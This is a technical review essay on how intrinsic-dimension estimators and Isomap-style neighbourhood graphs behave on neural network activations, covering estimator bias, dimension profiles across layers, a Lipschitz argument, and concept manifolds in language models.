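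A higher neighbour rank measures dimension at a larger scale. For example, suppose 10,000 random points lie on a flat strip 10 units long and 0.1 wide. The nearest neighbours are about 0.005 away, much less than the strip's width, so TwoNN gives about 2. The 512th and 1,024th neighbours are about 0.26 and 0.51 away, almost entirely along the strip's length, so Gride with those ranks gives about 1. A smaller sample also increases the scale. With only 100 points on the strip, second neighbours are about 0.1 away, and TwoNN gives a value between 1 and 2.

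The right answer depends on whether the strip's width is noise or part of the structure. Noise can distort estimates at low ranks, while curvature, edges and uneven density can distort them at high ranks. If the estimate stays the same over a wide range of distances, the choice of rank matters less. Some studies average over several ranks, which hides whether such a plateau exists.

In high dimensions, a wide range of ranks covers only a narrow range of distances. Going from the first neighbour to the 64th multiplies the radius by about 64^(1/d), which is 8 at d = 2 but only 1.23 at d = 20 and 1.04 at d = 100. An estimate that stays constant from rank 1 to rank 64 is therefore good evidence of a plateau on a two-dimensional surface, but almost none on a 100-dimensional cloud, where all those neighbours are at nearly the same distance.

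### Tests against known dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer found that TwoNN and maximum likelihood both underestimated intrinsic dimension by a growing margin in high dimensions. They tested the estimators on clouds of 5,000 points filling solid balls, and changing the number of neighbours did not remove the error.

Binnie and colleagues tested 13 estimators on a larger collection of shapes. The table gives average estimates from 5,000 points for four of these estimators, including DANCo, which also uses the angles between neighbours.

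| Shape | True dimension | TwoNN | Gride | Maximum likelihood | DANCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled sheet | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Cube | 10 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Cube | 17 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 17.0 |
| Cube | 24 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Cube | 70 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 69.6 |
| Curved manifold in 72 dimensions | 12 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |

These figures overstate the estimators' accuracy, because they come from whichever settings gave the result closest to the true dimension, and nobody can choose settings that way when the true dimension is unknown. With one setting for all shapes, maximum likelihood gives 39.9 for the 70-dimensional cube, and DANCo gives about 17 for the 12-dimensional manifold.

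On the largest cube, TwoNN's estimates were 28 too low on average, but their standard deviation across 20 samples was only 0.6, so repeating the measurement would not have exposed the error. Gride's estimate rose only slightly with more data, from 38.4 with 625 points to 41.8 with 5,000. Even if every further doubling of the sample added as much as these three did on average, Gride would need about 25 more doublings, or more than 100 billion points, to reach the true value of 70.

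Much of this underestimation comes from edge effects. In a 70-dimensional ball, 97% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every point is close to the boundary. A search ball around such a point soon extends past the boundary, where there are no data points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d.

Schulte and Rügamer note that many papers acknowledge the bias and treat their estimates as lower bounds. This is unsafe because the estimators sometimes overestimate. TwoNN, Gride and maximum likelihood all overestimate the dimension of the 12-dimensional manifold in the table, and Binnie and colleagues found that overestimation is common on the sets of rotation matrices, which have no edges. Maximum likelihood with large neighbourhoods gave more than 6 for rotations in four dimensions, which form a six-dimensional manifold, and less than 6 for a six-dimensional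 sphere.

Noise also pushes most estimates upward. When Binnie and colleagues added Gaussian noise to spheres and rotation matrices, it affected every estimator, and for some, a standard deviation of 0.01 changed the result significantly. The correlation integral, which counts the pairs of points within each of two radii, was the most resistant. But it was also among the worst underestimators, giving 36 for the 70-dimensional cube and 3 for a nine-dimensional paraboloid. Activations may be both noisy and high-dimensional, so the upward and downward errors could partly cancel, and researchers can't tell which is larger from the estimate alone.

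### Correcting the bias

DANCo gets close to 70 on the largest cube because it is calibrated against samples of known dimension. It computes statistics of the distances and angles between neighbours, computes the same statistics for equally large samples from spheres of each possible dimension, and returns the dimension that matches best. This works when the data resemble the spheres. On a ten-dimensional manifold with uneven density and curvature, DANCo's best result was 8.8, and with common settings it gave 7.0 to 7.3. Binnie and colleagues caution that a correction can make estimates worse. The correlation integral is already accurate on rotation matrices, so raising its estimates to offset a supposed bias would make them too high.

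An older estimator called IDEA extrapolates instead. It estimates the dimension on subsamples of different sizes, fits a curve that levels off, and reports the level the curve is approaching. However, the available samples may be a poor guide to that level. Gride's estimates for the 70-dimensional cube were 38.4, 39.3, 40.1 and 41.8 as the sample doubled three times, and it would be hard to infer from these that the true dimension is 70.

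Other methods address the choice of scale. One adjusts the neighbourhood size in maximum likelihood estimation to suit the data. Another, TLE, uses the distances between all pairs of neighbours, not only those from the central point, so it can work with smaller neighbourhoods. TLE needed relatively little data in the benchmarks but still performed poorly above about six dimensions. No estimator Binnie and colleagues tested performed consistently well on the curved and unevenly sampled shapes, which are probably the most similar to activations.

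### How an analyst's choices affect the result

Decisions made before estimating intrinsic dimension can greatly affect the result, as a study from physics shows. In *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026) used neural networks that simulate a quantum field on a lattice. They trained one network for each point on a 19 × 19 grid of couplings, the two numbers that specify each version of the theory, then trained encoders to compress each network's weights into 16 numbers. The resulting points represent weights, not activations, but the case is useful because the correct dimension is known. An encoder that keeps only the information about the couplings should produce a two-dimensional cloud.

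Göbel and colleagues first tried TwoNN but dropped it because its estimates did not stabilise as they varied the subsample size. The regular grid may be the reason. On an exact square grid, a point's first and second neighbours are equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is always 1 and TwoNN's estimate is infinite. An encoder distorts the grid, but many ratios could remain close to 1, and random subsampling would break up the pattern and change the estimate. Maximum likelihood with ten neighbours is much less sensitive to the grid structure and gives 2.16 at interior points of an exact grid.

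They therefore used maximum likelihood with ten neighbours, after projecting each cloud onto its first five principal components to reduce noise. The estimated dimension was 2.01 for their own encoder, 3.68 for a standard autoencoder, and 4.88 for a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness during training. They concluded that the two autoencoders retain structure unrelated to the couplings.

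The projection affects these three estimates differently. For the paper's own encoder, the first two components hold 98.5% of the variance, so keeping five discards at most 1.5%. The variational autoencoder needs about 15 components to reach 95%, so the projection removes much of its variation and leaves a cloud of at most five dimensions. The estimate of 4.88 is close to that limit. The evidence supports the claim that the original cloud has more than two dimensions, but the true number could be 5 or 12.

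The same study shows that linear dimension can be much higher than intrinsic dimension. Göbel and colleagues trained a variant of their encoder with an extra penalty on correlations between the 16 numbers, which encourages the cloud to spread in many directions. Capturing 95% of the cloud's variance took about 13 components, but its estimated intrinsic dimension was only 2.36, as one would expect from a sheet bent through many directions.

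The true intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is usually unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, used TwoNN to compare fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, with in-context learning, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Using final-token activations from 5,000 prompts per dataset, they found a lower intrinsic dimension after fine-tuning than with in-context learning. They report that Diego Doimo and colleagues, in a study from the same year, generally found a higher one after fine-tuning.

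Janapati and Ji checked that their TwoNN estimates correlated with maximum-likelihood estimates, but the two estimators are likely to be wrong in the same cases. A comparison between two conditions is reliable only if the estimator's bias is similar in both, and fine-tuning could change the density or noise of the activation cloud as well as its dimension. Finding out which result holds would require running both conditions on the same prompts and reporting the estimates over a range of distances.

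## What dimension profiles across layers show

A set of inputs produces a cloud of activations at each layer of a network, and researchers often estimate the dimension of each cloud and plot it against depth. In many trained networks this curve, called the dimension profile, rises in the early layers and falls later. A common interpretation is that the network first spreads its inputs over a higher-dimensional manifold and then compresses them onto a lower-dimensional one. This interpretation can hold even if the estimates are too low at every layer, but they must rise and fall with the true dimension.

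### Image classifiers and protein models

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues studied 14 convolutional networks that could sort photographs into the roughly 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. For each of the seven largest categories, they passed 500 images through a network and applied TwoNN at a selection of layers. In two of the three network families, VGG and ResNet, the average estimate climbed to between 100 and 120 at 20 to 40% of the network's depth, then fell to around 10 at the output, a rise and fall they called a hunchback.

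The height of the peak is unreliable because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues therefore treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound. The low values near the output are more trustworthy. Using about 2,000 training images from all categories, they estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer at about 12 in ResNet-152, the lowest, and about 25 in AlexNet, the highest. Networks with lower estimates also made fewer mistakes on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate and the error rate.

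Two controls suggest that the profile depends on what the network has learned. In a VGG network with random weights, the profile was nearly flat. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimated dimension rose through the second half of the network instead of falling.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found a similar rise in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They averaged each input's activations over all its positions and applied TwoNN to the averages. In three sizes of ESM-2, which fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences, the estimate peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, from the smallest model to the largest. It then settled between 5 and 7 for much of each model's depth before rising again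 towards the output. In three sizes of Image GPT, which generates images pixel by pixel, the peaks were about 25, 28 and 32. The estimate dropped to about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the layers, and the two larger models had a second, lower peak after that.

Neighbouring points also had the most in common in the low stretch after the first peak. In these layers of ESM-2, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours, excluding close relatives, came from the same evolutionary superfamily, compared with about 40% at the last layer. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that researchers can use a dip in the profile to find the layers with the most meaningful representations without labelled data.

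### The peak in language models

In language models, by contrast, abstract information seems to appear at the peak itself. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) examined five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and D = 4,096. They drew 50,000 excerpts of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, split them into sets of 10,000, and recorded the activation at each excerpt's final token. They estimated dimension with Gride and chose the neighbour ranks for each model and collection by looking for a plateau, typically comparing the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Halving or doubling the ranks barely changed the profiles.

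In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The estimates were in the tens at most layers, far below D. Shuffling the words of the text removed most of the peak. In Pythia's published training checkpoints, the peak grew as training went on.

Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. The number of tokens in a sentence became harder to recover as the peak began. Classifiers for swapped words, semantically odd words, sentiment and toxicity all reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak. Excerpts that were neighbours in one model's peak layers also tended to be neighbours in another's. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a model first forms a full linguistic abstraction of its input.

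Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. The correlation between the peak's starting layer and the model's average next-token surprisal was 0.65 (p = 0.01). The peak's height correlated more weakly with surprisal (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both figures come from only 15 combinations of model and text collection, and the three points for each model are not independent. Cheng and Antonello (2024) also report in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that a layer's estimated dimension corresponds closely to how well its activations predict brain responses to language.

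Valeriani and colleagues had found meaning represented most strongly at the dip, and in a preliminary test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, neighbouring points again shared the same sentiment most often at the first dip. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method. They trained classifiers on final-token representations, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged representations over tokens and examined nearest neighbours. A classifier can recover information that has little effect on which points are closest, so both results could be correct. If they are, neither a high nor a low dimension estimate is a general sign of abstraction.

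### Dimension as a training signal

Researchers can also hold the layer fixed and compare estimates over the course of training. Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, sampled up to 60,000 token activations from the last layer, applied TwoNN to each token's 128 nearest neighbours, and averaged the results. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on dialogues, the average fell by 1.19 standard deviations for held-out dialogues but changed by 0.1 or less for Wikipedia and Reddit text.

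Ruppik and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 197, where sums wrap around to zero on reaching 197. In the runs that eventually generalised, the average local dimension of the training data first rose, then dropped at about the time accuracy on unseen sums began to climb. Networks trained on only 10 or 15% of the possible sums did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and their average dimension stayed high. The researchers describe the drop as a predictor of grokking, but it coincides with the rise in accuracy, so it is better described as a sign that grokking is under way. It is still useful because measuring it requires no held-out data.

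In a model trained to recognise emotions, the average dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose slowly to about 8 while the loss on held-out data increased. Ruppik and colleagues interpret the later rise as overfitting. However, the model was also getting better at recognising rare emotions during part of this period, so stopping training at the minimum would have sacrificed that improvement.

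The dimension estimate doesn't always fall as a model learns. Janapati and Ji fine-tuned two Llama models on eight datasets and found that the estimate sometimes dipped at first but generally rose afterwards. Some large gains in accuracy on held-out data coincided with drops in the estimate, but the relationship was not consistent. Ruppik and colleagues rely only on changes from a model's own starting value, because the absolute numbers depend on the sample and neighbourhood size. Even those changes need checking against accuracy on each new task.

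### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that rising profiles cannot reflect the true dimension, even approximately. Their argument has four steps.

1. Almost every layer is a Lipschitz map, which means that there is some number L such that two points a distance r apart end up at most Lr apart. Linear and convolutional layers have this property, as do the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation.
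2. A Lipschitz map f cannot raise the pointwise dimension. Every input within distance ρ of a point x lands within Lρ of f(x). The share ν of the output cloud within Lρ of f(x) is therefore at least the share μ of the input cloud within ρ of x. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative for small radii, reverses the inequality:

   log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

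As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the constant log L stops mattering, so the left side becomes the dimension of the output and the right side the dimension of the input. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the true dimension cannot rise with depth. TwoNN, maximum likelihood and Gride are all meant to estimate the pointwise dimension, but their estimates do rise, so they do not track it, and a constant bias cannot explain the discrepancy.

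The result also holds for a union of manifolds, because the pointwise dimension is defined separately at each point. Schulte and Rügamer found that in convolutional networks, estimates for individual image categories also rise, so mixing categories does not explain the pattern.

The first step has exceptions, but they do little to support the usual interpretation. Self-attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, but most language models bound them by normalising activations just before this operation. Some networks also contain a hard, discontinuous switch that sends different inputs through different components. This can split the set of activations into finitely many pieces and move them apart, but doing so doesn't raise the set's dimension.

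A more serious problem arises when researchers record only part of a layer, because the theorem compares the whole outputs of consecutive layers. In a transformer, the activation at one position depends on activations at other positions in the previous layer, so the cloud for a single position can gain dimensions from those other positions. For vision transformers, Schulte and Rügamer recorded a special summary vector that starts out identical for every image and gathers information from the rest of the image through the layers. The cloud of these vectors begins as a single point, with dimension zero, so its true dimension can rise, though not above the dimension of the input images.

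The theorem does apply to the convolutional networks, where the measurements cover whole layers, and it conflicts with a result in *Pre-processing and Compression* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024). Konz and Mazurowski trained six convolutional networks on four natural and seven medical image datasets. The peak estimate was roughly double the estimate for the raw images, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 across datasets. They suggest that the networks describe the images with more degrees of freedom than necessary. But a Lipschitz network cannot double the number of degrees of freedom, so at least one of the two estimates must differ from the true dimension.

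For language models, the stronger objection is the earlier result that the true dimension is zero at every layer, since the possible texts are countable. The same applies to the transformers that Valeriani and colleagues studied, because proteins are sequences of about 20 kinds of amino acid and Image GPT reduces every pixel to one of 512 colours. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the result to ordinary image networks, because they regard the light that a camera records as continuous and its digital storage as an approximation.

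This result is correct, but it has little bearing on what an estimator measures. The fractions between 0 and 1 are also countable, so they have dimension zero, but they are dense in the interval, and 10,000 of them sampled uniformly across it would give a TwoNN estimate of about 1. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so 10,000 excerpts are too few to determine whether the full set of activations is discrete at some tiny scale.

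### A strip that seems to gain a dimension

The theorem describes what happens as the radius shrinks to zero, while an estimator depends on the distances between sampled points. Suppose 1,000 random points lie on a flat strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide. The average gap between points along the strip is 0.001, ten times the width, so each point's nearest neighbours lie almost entirely along the strip's length, and TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1.1. If a layer then stretches the width to 1 and leaves the length unchanged, the same points fill a square, and TwoNN estimates about 2.

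The true dimension is 2 both before and after the layer. A million points on the original strip would have been enough to show this, since nearest neighbours would then be about 0.000005 apart, a twentieth of the width. The layer is Lipschitz, with L = 10,000, so the theorem holds. But with 1,000 points, nearest neighbours in the stretched square are about 0.016 apart, and the inequality relates this distance to a radius of 0.0000016 on the original strip. Usually no two of the 1,000 points are that close on the strip. The contribution of the constant log L vanishes in the limit, but it can be larger than everything else in the formula at the distances an estimator uses.

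The change in the estimate is therefore real. The layer made a variable large enough to affect which points are neighbours, so the effective dimension, meaning the rate at which neighbours accumulate over a stated range of distances, rose from about 1 to about 2.

Ansuini and colleagues produced a similar effect with real images. They added a random brightness to each handwritten digit, the same for every pixel in the image, which stretched the cloud along one direction. The estimated dimension of the input images fell from about 13 to about 3, although the true dimension cannot have fallen, because the change added a variable and removed none. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of digits correctly. Its profile rose before it fell, whereas the profile of a network trained on the original digits did not rise. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that early layers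 may remove strong but irrelevant variation, such as brightness, and so expose the variables it had hidden. This would also explain how a peak can reach double the estimate for the raw images, as Konz and Mazurowski found.

Others had noticed the problem before Schulte and Rügamer. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ansuini and colleagues (2019) suggested that the "real" dimension of natural images may be infinite, and that noise and sample size determine an effective dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor makes its measured dimension 1, and that estimating dimension from a discrete set of points can make it appear to increase with depth.

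### What drives the estimates

To find out what produces the profiles in language models, Schulte and Rügamer passed 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They applied Gride to the final-position activations with six pairs of neighbour ranks, from the first and second to the 32nd and 64th, and averaged the results. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

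The ambient dimension is 4,096 at every layer, so it cannot be the cause. The angles between activations cannot be the cause either, because the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. But activations did move apart from layer to layer, and in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If a point's 32nd and 64th neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, the ratio of those distances is 1.10, which corresponds to a dimension of about 7. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio drops to 1.05 and the estimate doubles to about 14.

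Schulte and Rügamer link this growth to the length of the activation vectors, which increases with depth in a similar pattern. But greater length alone cannot raise the estimate. If a layer doubled every vector, the distances would become 20 and 22, and their ratio would stay the same. Vector lengths also tend to fall with depth in the convolutional networks they tested, even though the estimated dimension rises there too. For the estimate to rise, the distances have to grow by different factors. This could happen if each layer adds variation in new directions, which, like independent noise, adds a similar amount to every squared distance.

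Their other candidate, von Neumann entropy, does measure how variance spreads over directions. It is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a cloud's variance along its i-th principal component. It is zero when all the variance lies along one direction and ln n when the variance is spread equally over n directions. The narrow strip's entropy is almost zero before the stretch and ln 2, or 0.69, after it. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives about 1 before and 2 after, much like TwoNN. In the language models, entropy rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, closely following the dimension estimates. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in convolutional networks and vision transformers. They conclude that a dimension profile mainly reflects how evenly variance is distributed over linear directions.

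The match rests on a visual comparison, and two curves that both rise and fall can look alike for different reasons. Evidence from Ansuini and colleagues also suggests that variance is not the whole explanation. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. They then applied TwoNN to a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations. The estimate for the cloud was far higher and kept growing with the number of points, while the estimate for the activations stayed stable.

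The number of principal components had a similar profile in trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, whereas the TwoNN profile was flat before training and humped afterwards. TwoNN therefore responds to structure that at least one common measure of variance misses. This doesn't directly contradict the entropy explanation, because a 90% cutoff and an entropy summarise the variance differently. Entropy may account for much of a profile's shape, but not for the low estimates in the last hidden layer.

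### Which interpretations survive

The theorem applies directly to convolutional networks and rules out the claim that they expand their data onto a manifold of higher dimension. For language models, the activations do not determine a manifold dimension. Mabrok, who found an hourglass-shaped profile, interprets the estimates as the dimensions of smooth manifolds. The zero-dimension result does not refute this, because a countable set can lie on a smooth manifold, just as the fractions lie on a line. But the same set also lies on manifolds of other dimensions, and choosing one requires an assumption about which distances matter that the profile cannot provide.

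A claim about effective dimension still holds if it states the scale. For instance, one could report that, among 10,000 excerpts, the number of neighbours between the 32nd and the 64th grows faster with distance at layer 10 than at layer 1. A claim of this kind is enough for the abstraction phase that Cheng and colleagues describe. Their classifiers and shuffled text show that the middle layers process language differently, and the peak marks where this happens. Whether the model needs the extra effective dimensions is a separate question, which they propose testing by removing layers or restricting their dimension. The training signal of Ruppik and colleagues is also unaffected, because the theorem compares successive layers of one network, not the same layer before and after training.

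Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's estimates should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is a sound test for estimators of the true dimension. But an estimator would have to return 2 to pass it on the strip, even for 1,000 points whose spread across the strip is a tenth of the gap between them, and it would then also count noise of that size as a dimension. Researchers who want the effective dimension should not expect their estimates to pass.

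Even at a fixed neighbour rank, the scale changes from layer to layer, because the 32nd neighbour may be much farther away in one layer than in another. Reporting the neighbour distances alongside the dimension estimates would show how much the scale changes. Repeating the Gaussian comparison at every layer would show how much of the rise and fall in estimated dimension comes from the spread of variance, and where nonlinear structure affects the estimate.

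## Geodesic distance from neighbourhood graphs

Researchers also use nearest neighbours to estimate geodesic distances, which are measured along a manifold. Geodesic and straight-line distances are almost equal for nearby points, so a chain of short steps between data points can approximate a long path on the manifold.

### Isomap

Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, turned this idea into a three-step algorithm called Isomap.

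1. Link each point to its neighbours, either the K nearest points or every point within a fixed radius. The result is a neighbourhood graph.
2. Give each link a length equal to the straight-line distance between its ends. The estimated geodesic distance between two points is the total length of the shortest chain of links that joins them.
3. Find coordinates in a few dimensions whose straight-line distances match these estimates as closely as possible. This step, called classical multidimensional scaling, is unnecessary if only the distances matter.

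Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) tested Isomap on 698 computer-generated images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, so the ambient dimension was the same as Llama-3.1-8B's. With K = 6 neighbours, Isomap's three coordinates had correlations of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 with the face's left-right pose, its up-down pose and the direction of the light. The high ambient dimension was therefore no obstacle in this test, where the intrinsic dimension was 3 and the data were clean.

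When 20 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, adjacent points are 0.313 apart in a straight line. The path between opposite points takes ten hops, so their graph distance is 3.13. The true distance along the circle is 3.14, and the estimate is slightly low because each hop cuts across the arc. If a false link joins two opposite points directly, the estimate for that pair drops to 2.

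Noise has the opposite effect. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates adds about 0.82 to every squared distance. Adjacent points are then about 0.96 apart, and the ten hops total about 9.6. The straight-line distance between opposite points grows only to 2.2, so the distortion ratio is 4.4 instead of 1.57. Linking points that are farther apart reduces this error because paths with fewer hops accumulate less noise, but each hop then cuts across more of the circle.

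| Points linked on each side | Hops to the opposite point | Distance without noise | Distance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.13 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.09 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.2 |

The noisy estimate comes closest to 3.14 with nine links on each side, when every point is linked to every other point except the one opposite. It is accurate there only because the two errors cancel. More data would not help, because with 200 points and links only between adjacent ones, the noisy path would measure about 91. Projecting the data onto a few dimensions helps if the projection preserves the circle. In three dimensions, the same noise adds only 0.0006 to each squared distance, and the ten hops total 3.14.

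### The accuracy guarantee

In 2000, Mira Bernstein and colleagues proved that graph distances can match geodesic distances to any chosen accuracy. Li (2018), in *Isomap*, a set of lecture slides, restates their theorem, which covers points lying exactly on a manifold. Let d_M be the geodesic distance between two points and d_G the graph distance. For chosen tolerances λ₁ and λ₂ below 1, the theorem states that

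(1 − λ₁) d_M ≤ d_G ≤ (1 + λ₂) d_M

for every pair of points, under four conditions:

- **Sampling density.** Every place on the manifold is within a distance δ of some data point. The graph includes every possible link up to a length ε_min, and δ is at most λ₂ε_min/4.
- **Bending.** No link is longer than ε_max, which is less than (2/π)r₀√(24λ₁). Here r₀ is the radius of the tightest bend in any geodesic on the manifold.
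- **Folding.** ε_max is also less than the branch separation s₀. Any two points closer than s₀ in space are at most πr₀ apart along the manifold, so no link can jump between distant folds.
- **Convexity.** The manifold has no holes or notches that a shortest path would have to go around.

*Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface* (Arias-Castro and Chau, 2020) reports that later work replaced the last condition with a limit on how sharply shortest paths can bend.

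For an accuracy of 5% in both directions, the conditions require links on the unit circle to be shorter than 0.70 and δ to be at most 0.0087, which takes about 360 points. Since 20 points gave an error of 0.4%, the conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, though they still show how quickly the requirements grow with dimension. With the same r₀ and a regular grid of points, a surface needs about 6,600 points per unit of area, and a ten-dimensional manifold needs more than 10²² per unit of volume.

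Arias-Castro and Chau also describe how the relative error depends on the link length r. One part is proportional to δ/r, because the path must detour to reach data points, and another is proportional to r², because links cut corners. The error bound is smallest when r is proportional to δ^(1/3), which makes the bound proportional to δ^(2/3). Halving it takes roughly 2^(3d/2) times as many random points in d dimensions, which is 8 times as many on a surface and about 33,000 times as many in ten dimensions. Reconstructing the surface from the points and measuring paths on it makes the error proportional to δ², which they prove is the best possible rate. Halving the error then takes only about 32 times as many points in ten dimensions, but the reconstruction in their proof is too slow to use in practice.

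### Choosing the number of neighbours

If each point has too few links, the graph breaks into pieces with no path between them, and the distance from one piece to another is undefined. A fixed radius isolates points in sparse regions, while a fixed number of neighbours, K, separates tight clusters. For example, a dataset might have 100 prompts for each day of the week, with the activations for each day forming a tight cluster. If K is 50, the nearest neighbours of every activation belong to the same day, so the graph has at least seven pieces. Raising K enough to join them can also create shortcuts, which are links between points that are far apart along the manifold.

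Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, tested Isomap on 1,000 points from a rolled sheet. With a linking radius of 5, Isomap worked on the clean data but produced a sheet with gross folds after they added a little noise. They objected that choosing the right radius requires knowing the manifold's shape, which is what the researcher is trying to discover.

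In a reply published alongside the comment, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford showed that the method flattened the same noisy sheet correctly with a radius of 4.6. They recommended looking for a range of radii over which the graph stays connected and flat coordinates reproduce the graph's distances well. The range was 3.5 to 6.2 for the clean sheet and 3.5 to 4.6 for the noisy one. The method tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the gap between turns with 1,000 points, and up to 20% with 2,000 points.

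Their check works for a rolled sheet because the sheet is intrinsically flat. Distances around a circle don't match straight-line distances in any flat space, so a loop of weekdays would fail the check even if every link were correct. For loops, a safer check is whether the graph distances stay stable as K changes.

### Finding shortcuts

One shortcut can corrupt many distances. Suppose 100 points lie along an open curve whose two ends nearly meet, and a false link joins the ends. If that link is as long as the gap between adjacent points, it shortens the graph distance for 1,225 of the 4,950 pairs and turns the curve into a loop.

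Removing the longest links doesn't reliably eliminate shortcuts, because shortcuts aren't always longer than correct links. A better test is to remove a link and measure the shortest remaining path between its ends. Removing a correct link usually leaves a short path through nearby points, so a long path suggests that the link was a shortcut.

Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, combine this test with a measure of how well the points around a link are connected. They find the smallest average number of hops needed to move the neighbours of one end of the link onto the neighbours of the other. In a well-connected region, the two groups overlap or lie about one hop apart. Around a shortcut, the only route may be across the link itself, which takes three hops. The link's Ollivier–Ricci curvature is 1 minus this average, so it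 ranges from −2 to 1. With their settings, the algorithm sets aside every link with a curvature of −0.2 or less, then restores those whose ends are still joined by a path no longer than about 13 times the linking radius.

On ten synthetic shapes, the algorithm removed almost no correct links and, on average, between 89 and 100% of the shortcuts. Using curvature alone also removed 11 to 18% of the correct links. All ten shapes were curves in a plane or surfaces in three-dimensional space, so the results don't show how well the algorithm works on activations. Gashler and Martinez (2012) offer another algorithm, CycleCut, which never splits the graph and is guaranteed to remove every shortcut under certain conditions.

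Saidi and colleagues count a link as a shortcut only if its ends are more than (π + 1)r₀ apart along the manifold. On the unit circle this threshold is 4.14, but no two points are more than 3.14 apart along the circle, so even a link between opposite points doesn't qualify. Their algorithm is meant to remove links between separate folds and may leave links that cut across a single round loop.

### Distances along concepts

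Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why graph distances in a language model might reflect distances between concepts. They treat a concept as a set of values, such as the years of a century, with a distance d between any two. They assume that each value corresponds to one unit vector, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that the vectors for two nearby values have cosine similarity g(d²), where g is smooth and decreases from 1 at d = 0.

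The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) · d. Every short step along the manifold is therefore the same multiple of the step between values, so the total length of a path on the manifold is proportional to its length in the concept. The theory doesn't restrict the cosine similarity of values that are far apart.

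Modell and colleagues tested this prediction on three concepts. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used the GPT-2 activations that Engels and colleagues had isolated with a sparse autoencoder. For colour names and days of the year, they used 3,072-dimensional vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. For each concept they used the smallest K that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for the years.

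Ordering the years by graph distance from 1900 almost reproduced their chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But graph distance was not proportional to the number of years between dates, because recent years were farther apart. Modell and colleagues then placed the years on a logarithmic scale, using the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and distances between years had a correlation of 0.99 with graph distance. For days of the year, graph distance had a correlation of 0.97 with ordinary calendar distance. For colours, Modell and colleagues called a match between graph distance and distance around the colour wheel only weakly plausible.

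The result for days of the year is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the calendar fixes the scale in advance. The 0.99 for years is a weak test of the theory, because Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, and some scale will fit any open curve perfectly, since position along the curve is itself a scale. It does show that a simple formula describes the spacing of the years.

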